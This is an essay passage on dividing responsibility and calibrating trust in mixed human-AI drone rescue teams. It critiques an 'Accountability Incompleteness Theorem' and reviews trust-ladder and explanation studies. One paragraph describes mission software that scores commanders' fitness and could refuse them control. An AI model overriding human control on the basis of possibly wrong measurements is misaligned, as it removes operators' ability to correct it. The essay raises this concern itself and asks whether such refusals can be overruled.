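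Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest dividing a group's responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each member's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that member's arrival makes the group able to prevent the harm. The two travellers get half each. Suppose instead that the silver commander has to release a drone, and that either of two drones could then find the casualty. The commander's arrival makes the difference in four of the six possible orders and each drone's in one, so the commander's share is two thirds and each drone's is one sixth. A team of 11 has 2,047 possible groups to check. Yazdanpanah and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation and suggest more compact ways of describing each member's contribution.

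A drone can't pay its one-sixth share. Penalties may still help steer a learning agent's behaviour, but Yazdanpanah and colleagues regard retribution against software as meaningless. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument. A drone operator who makes the same argument should expect a similar ruling.

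Blaming the team as a whole is another possibility, but it too depends on human involvement. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues that a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action. A mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. On this view, taking people out of a team's decisions may make the team harder to blame as well as harder to control.

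All these judgments require a reliable history of the mission. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings describe a disaster response in which drones take pictures, people and software classify them, other people choose targets for food deliveries, and planning agents assign the flights. A mistake at any stage could cause an accident or lose a package. They discuss provenance tracking, which records each decision and the data behind it in a form that software can trace. They also warn that the records of a large system can become too big to analyse easily.

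### A theorem about divided responsibility

*The Accountability Horizon* goes further and argues that in some teams nobody can divide responsibility legitimately. Its Accountability Incompleteness Theorem starts from four axioms:

- **Attributability.** An agent bears responsibility only for outcomes that it causally affects.
- **Foreseeability Bound.** An agent's share can't be larger than the probability of the outcome, given its own action and what it knows.
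- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares of all agents add up to 1.

The theorem applies to teams with a mixed feedback loop, a circle of influence that includes at least one person and one artificial agent. Each artificial agent has a "compound autonomy" between 0 and 1. This is the probability that it does something its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by a measure of how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among artificial agents in such loops, and |C_min| the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof has four steps.

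1. The loop produces some outcome that nobody outside it affects. By Attributability, only the loop's members can share responsibility for it.
2. Autonomous agents are hard to predict, so no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can exceed that figure.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ).
4. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

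The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical trading system whose smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. With Λ = 0.621, the shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to assign all of the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.700, they can add up to only 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility is assigned to nobody.

In the drone team, the bronze commander steers by the drone's video, and her steering changes what the video shows. This is a loop of two, with a threshold of only 0.5. The paper recommends avoiding small loops, for instance by preventing agents from adapting to a reviewer's response within the same round of decisions. That may suit an office that reviews documents, but a drone that couldn't respond to its commander in flight would be out of her control.

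The paper also tests the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated teams, but the test could not have failed. The program calculated the unassigned part of responsibility as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ exceeds the threshold. Every team with a mixed loop and a Λ above its threshold therefore had unassigned responsibility, and no team below the threshold did. The paper describes the experiments as a test of internal consistency, not of real systems.

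Step 2 of the proof does not hold in general. Suppose a drone acts on information its commander can't see and lands on the wrong roof nine times out of ten. Its compound autonomy could be about 0.9, so step 2 would limit her foresight to 0.1. Yet anybody who has watched a few flights can foresee the wrong roof with a probability of about 0.9. The paper's appendix gives a more careful bound that adds the outcome's overall probability to a term for shared information. The main text leaves out the overall probability, which is the larger part of the bound when the outcome is common.

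Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. If a crash has a 1% chance of happening whatever the two members of a loop do, each can foresee it with a probability of about 0.01. Their shares then can't add up to 1, even if the drone has no autonomy. The paper claims that a full division always exists below the threshold. This requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1, which the paper takes from a legal theory of causation instead of proving. In practice, people often answer fully for unlikely harms. If a driver runs a red light and hits somebody, her responsibility isn't reduced to 1% because the chance of hitting somebody was only 1%.

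The requirement to divide responsibility completely among individual agents can also be challenged. It protects victims from a system in which everybody is partly involved and nobody answers for the harm, but the law can also protect them through joint and several liability. Under that rule, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of several defendants, even if nobody can say exactly who contributed what. The defendants may then settle the shares among themselves.

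The paper discusses this doctrine and acknowledges that its impossibility result depends on dividing responsibility among individuals. Assigning some responsibility to coalitions might allow a full allocation again, and the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the collective caused the outcome. The strategic definitions above already assign responsibility to groups. Relaxing Completeness also helps. If only 90% of the responsibility must be assigned, the threshold for a loop of three rises to 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.7, which the second trading case only just meets.

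Step 1 excludes some of the people one would most want to question. The model treats each agent's way of behaving as fixed, so a designer outside the loop has no effect on the outcome in the model, even though the designer chose how the agent behaves. If the model included the designer, the manufacturer and the organisation that sent the drone out, they could also be found responsible.

Even below the threshold, the axioms can assign part of the responsibility to a drone, which doesn't help a victim. If the drone's compound autonomy is 0.4, its commander can bear at most 0.6 of the responsibility, and the drone bears the remaining 0.4. Whether or not the theorem is right, it is sensible for a rescue service to avoid this by deciding before the mission which person or organisation will answer for each agent's actions.

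### Trust that matches reliability

Trustworthiness is a property of the team, while trust is a person's attitude towards it. Ramchurn and colleagues call a partnership "trustworthy by design" if its members can rely on each other, organise themselves around their strengths and weaknesses, and answer for their actions. A passed check can make a team more trustworthy without changing anyone's trust, and a badge that reads "verified" can change people's trust without making the team more trustworthy. Trusting a machine too much can be as dangerous as giving it too little to do. Some drivers, for example, have slept or watched videos in cars that still needed their attention.

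Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is, but matching the overall rate isn't enough. Suppose 80% of the planning agent's routes are good. A commander who accepts 80% of them at random makes the right decision in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% if she accepted every route. If she accepts every good route and rejects the rest, she is always right, and her acceptance rate is still 80%. Testers therefore need to record which routes she accepts as well as how many.

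*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes using trust to decide who does what during a mission. Each team member has a score that moves up or down a "ladder" as teammates see how it performs. The score combines capability (whether the member can do the task and is available), predictability (how likely it is to succeed) and integrity (whether it keeps to the team's goals and its legal and moral limits). If the most suitable member has a low score, the team may give the task to the next most suitable one.

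The researchers explored the idea in a computer simulation of four agents in a maze, with no human participants. Red squares are tokens for the agent that collects them but traps for some of the others, so agents may need to act differently at the same square. The combined score rose and fell during the runs, as the researchers had assumed it would. The simulation shows that a program can use such a score, but not that people's trust behaves the same way or that the team does better with the ladder.

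Adding up points can also hide what matters for a particular task. The simulation rates each agent from 0 to 3 on four functions. The collector and a "neutral" helper both total 9, but the helper scores 0 for gathering tokens. For the drone team, it would be safer to require integrity of every member, so that a drone's speed can't make up for ignoring stop orders. A proof that the drone follows its rules would be evidence of integrity, while flight tests would be better evidence of capability and predictability.

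The ladder can also work against the commander, because agents may score people too. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn suggest that the mission software assess whether commanders are fit and focused enough to take control, perhaps with head-mounted displays that monitor their attention. This could prevent an exhausted commander from causing a crash, but it also adds another way for the software to refuse her control, based on a measurement that may be wrong. A verifier should add that refusal to the model and check whether somebody else, such as the silver commander, can overrule it.

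Experiments on whether explanations help people calibrate their trust have had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence had no significant effect on combined performance. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct, which raises trust without calibrating it. Verhagen's firefighting experiment was more encouraging, because people who saw the possible consequences of each option stepped in more often when the stakes were high.

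These experiments tested explanations of individual decisions, whereas a proof covers every run of a model under stated assumptions. To test whether information about a proof helps people, researchers could give three groups of commanders the same drones. One group would see no certificate, another would see "human control: passed", and the third would see the exact requirement with its assumptions, such as a working radio link. Each group would fly some missions in which the assumptions held and some in which the link failed. If the full statement calibrates trust, the third group should rely on the override as much as the second while the link works, and less than the second once it fails.
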